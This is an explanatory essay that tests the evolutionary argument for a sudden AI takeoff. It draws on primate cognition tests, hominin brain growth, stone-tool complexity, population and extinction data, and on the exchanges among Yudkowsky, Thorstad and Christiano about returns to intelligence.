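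In *Old World monkeys compare to apes in the primate cognition test battery*, Vanessa Schmitt, Birte Pankau and Julia Fischer (2012) gave 18 baboons and macaques the tests that toddlers and chimpanzees had taken. The monkeys, whose brains are far smaller than a chimpanzee's, did about as well as the apes on most tasks. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Either a much larger brain makes little difference to these skills, or the tests are too coarse to detect the difference. If they are too coarse, the near-tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence of equal ability.

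These scores also cannot show a discontinuity, because the tests give only one reading for each living species and no earlier trend to compare it with.

### The extinct species in between

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor, and neither descends from the other. The two lineages have evolved separately for seven million years, so the difference between them combines fourteen million years of change, some of it in the chimpanzee lineage.

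Test scores from living chimpanzees and humans also cannot show whether reasoning, language and planning improved a little with each species from *Australopithecus* onwards or appeared together with *Homo sapiens*, because the scores would be the same in either case. Fossils settle the equivalent question for brain size because they fill the interval between 405 and 1,330 ml, but nobody can test the cognition of an extinct species. As Tattersall and colleagues note, a fossil skull does not reveal the density of neurons or the exact size of different brain regions, so tools and other remains are the main evidence of how extinct hominins thought.

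The gap looks so wide today partly because many smaller-brained hominins died out. Du and colleagues found that most lineages that disappeared from the skull record between about 1.7 million and 500,000 years ago had smaller brains than the hominin average. A few small-brained species lasted much longer, including *Homo floresiensis*, which survived until about 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If it were alive today, psychologists could test a toolmaking hominin with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's.

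## Whether tools, population and ecological impact show a jump

We can also test the first premise against what hominins achieved with their brains. Their tools, numbers and effect on other animals all broke with earlier trends, but hundreds of thousands of years apart.

### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools last so well that the record of them goes back 3.3 million years. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, used this record to date the beginning of cumulative culture, which is knowledge passed on and improved over generations until no one could have invented it alone. They measured a tool's complexity by the number of distinct steps needed to make it, such as rotating the stone or grinding its edge. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools made by other primates, by people untrained in stoneworking and by random flaking. These tools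 took between one and six steps.

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports how many steps it took to make hominin tools. From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, the number stayed within the range of the comparison group. For the next 1.2 million years it was 4 to 7, barely outside that range. After about 600,000 years ago it rose to between 5 and 18.

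Paige had already counted steps this way in his 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, using a method that Perreault and colleagues proposed in 2012. He collected published descriptions of 56 toolmaking sequences and checked each for 33 possible steps. A brush-tipped probe that chimpanzees make for catching termites took six steps. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, striking flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone took up to five steps. This sometimes produced what looked like a handaxe, so even a tool that appears carefully designed may not have needed much teaching. The longest sequence, for blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, had 19 steps.

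The median was 5 steps before about 800,000 years ago, 10 from then until the end of the last ice age, and 11.5 since. Stone tools therefore became about twice as complex in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago) but only slightly more complex after farming began.

The headline date for the change, 600,000 years ago, is highly uncertain. One Ugandan site has a seven-step sequence from 1.8 million years ago, one step longer than the chimpanzee probe, and Paige concluded in his thesis that hominins already relied on some cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. He also estimated when new records for the number of steps began to come faster. Assuming a single such acceleration, he placed it between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in the data and for the large number of recent sites, the interval widened to cover the whole period in the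 data.

Only 12 of the 56 sequences are older than 770,000 years. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence, so the longest sequences would cluster in the later period even if toolmakers had not improved. Sample size can't easily explain why the median doubled, since a larger sample does not by itself raise a median. But Paige's second measure, the number of kinds of tool found together at 1,195 sites and layers, was also compatible with a steady rate of accumulation throughout.

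### The case for other dates

Stone tools are only part of what hominins made. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi points out that ropes, nets and wooden structures may be older than the change in stone tools and have left no trace. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, accepts that hominins came to depend on cumulative culture 600,000 years ago, but his review also lists systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago and fire use by 780,000 years ago. *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues for an important change about 1.7 million years ago, citing longer toolmaking sequences and the spread of *Homo* into new regions.

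Other work favours a later start. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* finds only weak evidence, even for the first handaxes, that early toolmaking was so dangerous, slow or wasteful of material that hominins must have copied the technique from each other.

In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) looked beyond stone tools to 103 practices, including burial, beadwork and sea crossings. With advice from specialists, they scored how each one would have to be taught. They concluded that hominins could explain things to each other openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was the tipping point for modern language.

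They also tested whether practices that leave perishable or hard-to-detect evidence seemed to begin later than others, and found no significant tendency. This is reassuring about the order in which the surviving evidence appears, but the test can't cover practices that left no evidence.

An older view puts the decisive change much later, in a cultural transition between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. *Contextual Focus* (2013) describes this transition, which the archaeologist Steven Mithen called the "big bang" of human culture. But *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014) finds that many of the transition's supposed novelties had precursors, especially in Africa and the Near East, and that toolkits changed over tens of thousands of years. *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology* (Knudson, 2024) reports a newer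 study that also favours gradual change.

The rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago may still be real. Colagè and d'Errico cite an analysis by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel that found better preservation could not explain it. They also cite Stibbard-Hawkes, who showed that living African foragers leave few lasting symbolic objects, so a lack of such objects at earlier sites is poor evidence that people could not make them.

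Tool complexity also doesn't jump with *Homo sapiens*. In Paige's data, tools made by Neanderthals and their close relatives took 9 to 13 steps to make, with a median of 10.5. Those made by *Homo sapiens* before farming took 7 to 15, with a median of 10. The comparison covers only 17 tool-making sequences, but it shows no sign that our species was far ahead.

It is also somewhat unclear what a count of steps measures. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that a growing number of inventions does not prove that technology is becoming more complex. Paige and Perreault avoid this objection by counting steps directly, but a tool that takes more steps to make isn't necessarily more useful. Their measure also misses most of what people mean when they call humans overwhelming, because metalworking and industry replaced stone tools instead of adding steps to them.

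### Population

Population is a better measure of evolutionary success, though the early figures are very unreliable. The two oldest estimates in the table are the ones Hanson used, and the others are commonly used round figures.

| Date | People | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 10,000 | Inferred from genetics; could be wrong several times over |
| 750,000 BC | 500,000 | Little better than a guess |
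| 10,000 BC | 4 million | Estimates run from 1 to 10 million |
| AD 1800 | 1 billion | About 0.8 to 1.1 billion |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | A few per cent |

The other great apes now number roughly 700,000, including perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so there are about 12,000 people for every other great ape. Hunting and forest loss have inflated this ratio by reducing ape numbers, but even if there were once ten times as many apes, today's human population would outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

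This lead in numbers is recent. Living people vary less genetically than living chimpanzees do, which suggests that human ancestors had a smaller breeding population than chimpanzee ancestors for much of the past million years. Someone counting African apes and hominins 500,000 years ago might not have been able to tell which lineage would eventually number in the billions.

The table implies that population doubled about once every 230,000 years before farming. From 10,000 BC to 1800 the average doubling took about 1,500 years, and since 1800 it has taken 74 years. If population had kept growing at the pre-farming rate after 10,000 BC, it would now be only about 4 per cent larger. Instead it has doubled 11 times, which would have taken about 2.5 million years at the old rate.

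That is an enormous lead by the measure AI Impacts uses for technology, but it built up over 12,000 years. Population growth accelerated at least twice, and there is no known single step from millions to billions. The figures for the period before farming are too sparse to show whether growth also changed when toolmaking did or when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

### Extinctions and biomass

Hominins affected other species long before they were numerous. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, some 97 of the world's 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms disappeared, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. If such a genus normally lasts a few million years, only one or two of the 150 should have died out in those 40,000 years.

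Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to people and how much to climate. The climate changed sharply as the last ice age ended, but it had done so many times before without comparable losses. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside hominins, lost the smallest share of its large genera, around a fifth. Australia and South America, which people reached late, lost more than four-fifths. The clearest cases are on islands. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first human settlement, without any great change in climate that could explain it.

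If people were largely responsible for the extinctions of large animals, ecological impact comes closer to a jump than any other measure, at least within individual regions. But an abrupt impact doesn't require an abrupt gain in ability. Hunters whose skills had improved gradually over hundreds of thousands of years would still have had a sudden effect on a continent where the animals had never encountered humans.

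Biomass, the total weight of living things, shows a later change. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in each major group of organisms. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. The biomass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before the large-mammal extinctions, while the biomass of all mammals has roughly quadrupled because of people and their livestock.

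*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) gives a more detailed count, using population figures for several hundred species to model the rest. It estimates the live weight of wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 13 to 38 million, and that of marine mammals at about 40 million. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million, so humans weigh 10 to 30 times as much as all wild land mammals.

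At 50 kilograms each, the four million people alive in 10,000 BC would have weighed 0.2 million tonnes, well under 1 per cent of what wild land mammals had weighed before the extinctions. Even in 1800, a billion people would have weighed only about an eighth of what humans weigh today.

Biomass is a flawed measure of ability, because a species can become abundant by being useful to a more capable one. The world's cattle, for example, outweigh its people.

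### The measures compared

The table sets these results beside those for brain size and cognitive tests.

| Measure | When it left its earlier trend | Size of the change | Jump or steepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | About 3 to 2.5 million years ago | Ended roughly 16 million years ahead of the earlier trend | Steepening, though the early trend is uncertain |
| Cognitive tests | Unknown, because there is no earlier trend | Toddlers score about twice as high as apes on social tasks and about the same as chimpanzees on physical ones | Cannot be determined |
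| Steps in stone toolmaking | Probably about 600,000 years ago, possibly much earlier | Median rose from 5 to 10 | Probably a steepening |
| Population | After 10,000 BC, and again around 1800 | Doubling time fell from about 230,000 years to 1,500, then to 74 | At least two steepenings |
| Extinction of large mammals | 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, depending on the region | About 97 genera lost, against one or two expected | Close to a jump within some regions |
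| Human biomass compared with wild land mammals | After 10,000 BC, mostly since 1800 | From under 1 per cent to about 20 times as much | Steepening, from few early data |

Something clearly changed, so a weak form of the first premise holds. But hominins did not pull ahead on every measure at once. The largest changes, in population and biomass, also came last, which matters for the second premise, that a small change in minds caused the human jump.

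### What the late timing implies

The later a measure leaves its trend, the less likely it is that a genetic change was the direct cause. A link to genetic change is plausible for stone tools, because the rise after 600,000 years ago falls within the second burst of brain growth that Gingerich found. It is much less plausible for farming and industry, because people 50,000 years ago already had much the same brains as people today.

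*Contextual Focus* raises the same problem for the earlier cultural transition, since the last major growth in brain size ended well before it. The paper proposes that the transition came from a change in how people thought rather than in brain size, which skull volume can't rule out. But a new mutation is an unlikely trigger for farming, which began independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas. The peoples of the Americas had separated from those of Eurasia thousands of years before either began to farm, so a mutation that arose in one population when farming began could not have reached the other. Industry later spread around the world within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

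Human genes have changed since farming began, but in the best-known cases the cultural change came first. Key gives the example of adults' ability to digest milk, which evolved as people took up herding. In West Africa, clearing forest for crops brought more mosquitoes, and a gene variant that protects against malaria then became more common.

Defenders of the evolutionary argument can reply that a large late effect may require a small early change. Better learning or greater inventiveness might make little visible difference for thousands of generations while knowledge slowly builds up. Once existing inventions make new ones easier, progress can accelerate without further change in the brain.

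An invented example shows how large the delayed effect could be. Suppose each generation of one species has 99.9 per cent as much useful knowledge as the generation before, because it forgets slightly more than it discovers. A related species is very slightly better at learning, so each generation has 100.1 per cent as much as the last. At 25 years to a generation, the first species loses nearly all its knowledge over 300,000 years. The second doubles its knowledge every 17,000 years and ends up with about 160,000 times as much as it started with. Half of that total comes in the last 17,000 years, although the genetic difference was there from the beginning.

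So the late start of farming does not refute the second premise. Some biological difference must have been necessary, since chimpanzees lived through the same 12,000 years of mild climate without inventing farming. Neanderthals are a less useful comparison because they died out before that period began.

The reply weakens the case for a sudden jump, because in the example the decisive genetic change has almost no visible effect when it happens. The power comes much later, at a speed that depends on how fast knowledge accumulates. The example also doesn't require the genetic change to be small or sudden. If the ability to learn had improved gradually over a million years, knowledge would still have begun to grow once each generation gained more than it lost, and the rapid growth in human population could have come just as late.

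## What hominin brain growth says about returns to intelligence

The argument's third premise is that whatever made humans powerful would work again with further gains in intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to support this premise with evidence from the growth of hominin brains. He wanted to know the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms. If those returns are low, an AI that works on itself soon runs out of improvements worth making, but if they are high, each improvement helps it make the next.

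Hominins never redesigned their own brains, so their evolution can only show whether brains became harder to improve as they got better. Yudkowsky thought brains had not become harder to improve. He reasoned that if natural selection, which has no foresight, kept getting good results from small changes to brains, an AI that deliberately improved itself should do far better.

### The equilibrium argument

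An animal's organs share a limited supply of energy. If a little more energy would raise the animal's fitness (its average number of surviving offspring) more when used by the immune system than by the brain, natural selection would favour smaller brains and stronger immune systems until extra energy raised fitness equally in either. Yudkowsky expected any species that has had time to adapt to be near this balance.

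The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, the brain might then shrink, because a smaller one would be good enough, or grow, because each unit of brain tissue would do more and be worth more.

Whether a more efficient brain grows or shrinks depends on the value of extra thinking. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Similarly, a hominin that can already outwit any deer gains little from getting better at it. The brain could also shrink if one part of it limited what the rest could do. In Yudkowsky's example, free buns don't lead to many more hot dogs if each extra sausage costs more than the last.

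Yudkowsky concluded from the growth of hominin brains that bigger brains still produced noticeably better thinking and that better thinking still produced noticeably more offspring, so returns were not falling sharply at either stage. He compared this to the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

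In a short summary of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that brain growth should be read as evidence about fitness, "not as direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor from brain size". He did not claim to know how intelligence depends on brain size, and he thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in the brain's algorithms. Among living people, brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain part of that correlation. Difficult births might have stopped heads from growing even though larger brains would still have been useful.

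Human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of an ape's, so modest gains in thinking can't always require exponentially more hardware.

### How fast returns could have fallen

A simple model shows that brains can grow even while returns are falling. Let *B* be brain size and *a* the amount of thinking each unit of tissue can do, so that total thinking is *C* = *aB*. Maintaining the brain reduces fitness in proportion to *B*. The best size is the one at which another unit of tissue adds as much fitness as it takes away. The table shows how that size changes when better algorithms double *a*.

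| Fitness gained from thinking | Gain from each further doubling of thinking | Best brain size after *a* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| √*C* | 41 per cent larger than the last | Twice as large |
| log *C* | The same as the last | Unchanged |
| 1 − 1/*C* | Half as large as the last | 29 per cent smaller |

In all three cases, each extra unit of thinking is worth less than the one before, yet in the first case the brain still doubles. So the growth of hominin brains counts against returns that diminish as fast as a logarithm's or faster, but it is compatible with returns that diminish like a square root's.

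Hominin brain growth is some evidence against the most pessimistic of Yudkowsky's three scenarios, if fitness is a fair guide to ability. In that scenario, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", an AI's gains rise only with the logarithm of the work it puts in, and self-improvement soon peters out.

The result also assumes that each gram of brain tissue reduced fitness by the same amount throughout. In the logarithmic case, the best brain size is inversely proportional to that reduction. If better food cut the fitness lost per unit of energy to a third, the brain would triple in size without any improvement in its algorithms. Hominins did start eating more meat and, at some point, cooking. The evidence for fire use from 780,000 years ago comes shortly before the second burst of brain growth that Gingerich found, though the timing may be a coincidence.

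Yudkowsky thought that algorithms improved. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he argued, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because selection can change an organ's size quickly. But at the rate that Du and colleagues calculated for selection of typical strength, tripling the brain's size would take about 1.8 million years, and it actually took about 2.7 million. The pace of growth is therefore weak evidence that better algorithms were needed before larger brains could evolve.

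### Fitness and ability

Yudkowsky acknowledges that greater intelligence does not always bring greater reproductive fitness. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom he uses as an example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

For the argument about AI, the more serious problem is that a small gain in ability can bring a large gain in fitness. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do, although the forest as a whole receives no more light. If hominins used their brains mainly to outwit each other, brains could have kept growing even as each increase in size helped less with everything else. Yudkowsky conceded this for sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may have many more children. An AI working out how a protein folds gets no such advantage from being slightly better than its rivals.

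A computer model in González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, suggests that rivalry was not the main cause of hominin brain growth. It simulates females who use learned skills to obtain energy and divide it between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. By changing how they obtained energy and how quickly extra skill stopped bringing in more of it, he reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Human-sized brains evolved when females spent 60 per cent of their effort on problems they faced alone, such as finding food, 30 per cent on cooperation and 10 per cent on competition between groups. Contests between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but brain tissue needs so much energy that these did not settle at a human-sized brain. The model can't test sexual selection, since its females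 reproduce by cloning.

Returns to skill diminished for all seven species, steeply for four and gently for the other three, including *Homo sapiens*. The simulated brains therefore grew under diminishing returns, much as in the square-root case.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, used the same model to conclude, more surprisingly, that the large human brain was a by-product of selection for fertility. Brain size counts as a by-product because the model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on the amount of reproductive tissue, so selection directly favours only that tissue. Brains in the model still contribute to fitness, as the equilibrium argument requires, because they provide the skills that bring in energy, and some of that energy goes into reproduction.

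A news item from the KLI, an Austrian institute for research on evolution, cautions that the by-product theory would at least have to outperform models in which selection favours cognition. An earlier study that González-Forero cites found that selection must have acted on brain size itself. The model's fit to real species is also less impressive than it sounds, because he chose at least eight of its 26 settings by matching its results to observed data. Even so, simulated Neanderthal brains reached full size much earlier than the fossils indicate.

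### The cumulative-selection argument

If brains had become steadily harder to improve, progress should have slowed. Yudkowsky thought the evidence from skulls, throats suited to speech, tools and campfires looked like steady or slightly accelerating progress instead. Püschel and colleagues have since found that brain growth accelerated.

Time is a poor measure of how much selection took place, though. The more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on brains. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that selection on brains had become a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. Progress could then have looked steady over time even if each improvement took far more selection than the last.

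He replied with two standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose the carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of a population of size *N*. Then:

chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations it takes to do so ≈ 2 ln *N* ÷ *s*

With a 3 per cent advantage, a mutation has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because bad luck usually eliminates it while few individuals carry it. In a population of 500,000, ln *N* is 13.12, so a successful mutation takes 2 × 13.12 ÷ 0.03 = 875 generations to spread, or about 22,000 years at 25 years to a generation. Population size makes little difference to this time. An earlier blog post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives 768 generations for a population of 100,000. *Evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007) cites a textbook formula that uses ln(2*N*),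 which would raise the 875 generations to 921.

The size of the advantage makes far more difference, as the table shows for a population of 500,000.

| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,000 | 2.2 million |

Yudkowsky concluded that the advantage from each new mutation can't have become tiny, or brains would have stopped evolving. He therefore ruled out intense selection, steeply falling fitness returns and a small gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees all occurring together. If genetic research showed that selection on hominin brains had been enormous, he would take that as a sign that the gap in ability was enormous too.

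The table by itself is consistent with a large fall in returns. Even with an advantage of 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the one in Yudkowsky's example, a mutation could spread in a fraction of the 2.7 million years during which brains tripled. The average gain from a new mutation falls much faster than the advantage, because it equals the advantage (*s*) multiplied by the chance of spreading (2*s*), or 2*s*². If the advantage fell to a tenth, the average gain would fall to a hundredth, and brain growth should have slowed dramatically unless useful mutations became much more common. This is a stronger argument for his conclusion than the minimum advantage alone.

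But both formulas measure the advantage in offspring. Suppose selection on brains becomes ten times stronger, so that the same improvement in thinking brings ten times the benefit in offspring. A mutation that improves thinking only a tenth as much as earlier ones did then has the same *s* and spreads just as easily. The formulas therefore give the same result as they would if returns in ability had stayed steady.

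Yudkowsky considered this alternative but thought it took a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence. Yet he also called greatly intensified selection on hominin brains "extremely plausible", and intensified selection can mean that small differences in thinking have larger effects on fitness. If selection intensified because tools and language made thinking more useful for getting food, the extra value might carry over to an AI, but it would not if rivals merely became harder to outwit.

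The formulas also describe one new mutation at a time, but differences in brain size among living people come mostly from very many gene variants with small effects. Selection can enlarge brains by making many of these variants slightly more common, without any of them spreading to everyone.

### The missing competitors

Yudkowsky also argued that the dominance of a single intelligent species is evidence against falling returns, which slow the leader down and give others time to catch up. If full grammar was much harder to evolve than protolanguage, which has words but little grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to develop protolanguage while hominins were evolving grammar. Poison seems to have falling returns, since many species are poisonous and none has left all the others behind.

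This assumes that the other species were under similar selection, but ancestral chimpanzees may have had little use for protolanguage in the forest. If ability rose only with the square root of total selection, and hominin brains underwent a hundred times as much selection as chimpanzee brains, hominins would end up ten times as able despite diminishing returns. Yudkowsky also finds it very plausible that selection on hominin brains increased greatly, which is hard to reconcile with assuming equal selection on the two lineages.

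Poison is also a misleading comparison for intelligence, because one poisonous frog doesn't prevent another from being poisonous, whereas a capable hunter takes food from its competitors and may kill them. When two species depend on the same scarce resources, ecologists expect the better competitor to displace the other, which they call competitive exclusion. The first species to rely heavily on intelligence could therefore have kept out or eliminated later ones, whether returns to intelligence were rising or falling.

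*Homo sapiens* had close competitors until recently. Neanderthal brains grew from about 1,240 ml some 400,000 years ago to between 1,600 and 1,700 ml in several later individuals, according to measurements cited by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles. Those later brains were at least as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, and in Paige's data Neanderthal tools took about as many steps to make as *Homo sapiens* tools. Yudkowsky said falling returns to intelligence would produce near-equal rivals like these. But the Neanderthals are not strong evidence of falling returns, because they and modern humans both inherited a large brain from their common ancestors. Researchers still disagree about how far competition, climate and small numbers caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

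### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Steady progress can hide falling returns. Computer chips improved at a fairly regular pace between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling in their capacity required 18 times as much research. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this and other cases to argue that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively. He does not discuss human evolution, but the parallel is close. Fossils record the growth of brains but not how much selection went into it, just as the improvement in chips does not show the growing effort behind it. Thomas Püschel told Big Think that the variation his team found suggests selection differed in strength and duration between hominin lineages.

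Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation took no time, the remaining tenth would still limit the whole to ten times its original speed.

Nothing comparable stopped hominin brains from tripling in size. Yudkowsky suggested that one reason is that better algorithms and extra brain tissue each make the other more valuable, just as an innovation that improves every process by 1 per cent is worth more to a large company than to a small one. The fishing comparison leaves out this feedback, since catching one fish does not make the next one easier to catch.

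Thorstad also points out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and some other tasks has improved only linearly. Chess and Go are poor examples because their ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

Thorstad's objection to local evidence is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between the computer pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replied that a single point on a curve can't show that high returns will continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

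Hominin brains provide more than one data point, but they cover only the range from about 450 to 1,500 ml, and the AI systems in the argument would be far beyond that range. Yudkowsky saw no reason why improving minds should become sharply harder just above the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects progress to stop there, but it doesn't rule out a gradual decline in returns.

Since some Neanderthals had larger brains than most living people, Yudkowsky inferred that recent selection for brain size had not been strong. He allowed that the fitness returns on thinking might have levelled off, so that better algorithms now reduced the resources brains needed instead of making brains bigger. Average skull volume has reportedly fallen since the Ice Age, which fits this suggestion, though ScienceAlert notes that other researchers have heavily scrutinised the claim.

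Brains could shrink without thinking becoming less valuable overall. In González-Forero's model, cooperation reduces brain size because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. People who shared more knowledge might likewise have had less need for large brains.

### The evidence that would decide it

Fossils could settle the argument about missing competitors if palaeontologists found several lineages whose brains began to grow independently and in isolation from other large-brained hominins. If brain growth slowed at a similar size in all of them, with no sign that childbirth or scarce food was the limit, falling returns would be the likely explanation. If their brains kept growing until a more capable species arrived, the likely explanation would be competitive exclusion. *Homo floresiensis* lived apart on an island and kept a small brain, but one case can't show whether falling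 returns or a shortage of food was the cause.

Genes could provide a more direct test of the returns to intelligence. Geneticists would have to estimate how strongly selection favoured each of a series of gene variants that spread at different times, and how much each variant improved thinking. The oldest hominin DNA recovered so far is only about 400,000 years old, and the traces that selection leaves in neighbouring DNA fade over a similar period. Researchers also can't compare living people with and without a variant that everyone now carries. Laboratories can put the older version of a gene into animals or cultured brain tissue, but these experiments can't directly measure the gene's effect on hominin reasoning.

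If researchers overcame these obstacles, they could compare variants from two million years ago with variants from 300,000 years ago. If the later variants improved cognition about as much as the earlier ones under equally strong selection, Yudkowsky's reading would be right for that period. If they improved it far less, returns were already diminishing before brains reached their present size.

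## Whether evolution was selecting for what made humans powerful

The argument's fourth premise is that AI development will pass through a change like the one that made humans powerful. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts by expecting the opposite, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so someone will usually build it first. An AI slightly worse than an overwhelmingly powerful one would already transform the world.

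Chimpanzees look like a counterexample because they share most of the human design but have not transformed the world. Christiano argues that this is because natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being good at the things that made humans powerful.

### The changing selection pressures argument

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this argument in his 2020 reply, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes Christiano at length. How many offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends little on its ability to make technology, do science or pass on knowledge. The skills it does depend on overlap with these just enough for evolution to have eventually produced humans. A few simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees far better at technology, without selection ever having favoured those changes.

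Selection also changes direction when a species' surroundings change. A skill that made no difference before may start to matter, and the species then improves at it quickly. Christiano expects nothing similar in AI research as a whole, because developers always want useful systems.

An obvious objection is that intelligence turned out to greatly increase human fitness, which selection always favours. Christiano answers that selection can't favour skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. Intelligence also benefits groups far more than individuals, and selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know.

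If he is right, humans should outdo chimpanzees by much less on tasks that chimpanzees evolved to do. Toddlers and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, which loosely fits this prediction, but the results were no longer close by the time children were four.

An invented example shows how one measure can rise evenly under selection while another leaps. Suppose an animal's fitness is the sum of its memory and its ability to learn from others, and selection adds one point of fitness in every period. At first, better memory is the easier way to gain a point. After period 3, the animals move somewhere that rewards learning from others instead. Each extra point of learning multiplies the group's technology by ten, but the benefit comes too late and is shared too widely to affect any individual's fitness.

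| Period | Memory | Learning | Fitness | Technology | Technology if breeders select for it throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Fitness rises by one point every period, while technology stays flat and then grows a thousandfold in three periods. Breeders who wanted technology would have put every point into learning. Technology would then have grown at a constant rate from the start and reached 1,000 three periods sooner. Christiano's argument likewise implies that useful AI will arrive earlier and more smoothly. In an interview, he said it was conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both.

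The example assumes that learning could have improved at any time. If animals with fewer than 12 points of memory couldn't learn from others at all, the breeders would have had to improve memory first, and the last two columns would be identical. Much of the later debate is about whether human culture had prerequisites of this kind.

Christiano also set a limit on how strongly the human case can support the view that intelligence is inherently jumpy. Even if intelligence improves as smoothly as most technologies, there is some probability, *p*, that evolution would produce a jump because it had not been selecting for the relevant abilities. If intelligence is inherently jumpy, the probability of a jump is at most 1. Seeing the human jump can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is jumpy by at most 1/*p*.

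If *p* is one half, someone who was initially 20 per cent confident that intelligence is jumpy should end up at no more than 33 per cent. If *p* is one tenth, the same person could reach 71 per cent. The argument is only as strong as Christiano's story is plausible, and Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

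### Whether small changes can bring large gains

Yudkowsky and Christiano revisited the essay in a written exchange in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted part of the premise, agreeing that evolution was not selecting for general ability in either chimpanzees or humans, and that progress should therefore look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. He also found it very plausible that the first general AI would be weaker than a human mind.

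Yudkowsky denied that smooth progress followed from this. Whatever selection favoured, it produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape. He concluded that some small additions to a mind must bring competence in many new fields at once, and that AI researchers might find one before their narrower systems have transformed the economy. He called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gave reasons to think that AI will not follow evolution's curve and then assumed a smooth curve instead. He also thought that theories devised to explain away an awkward case often have a low prior probability, which means a small *p* in Christiano's formula.

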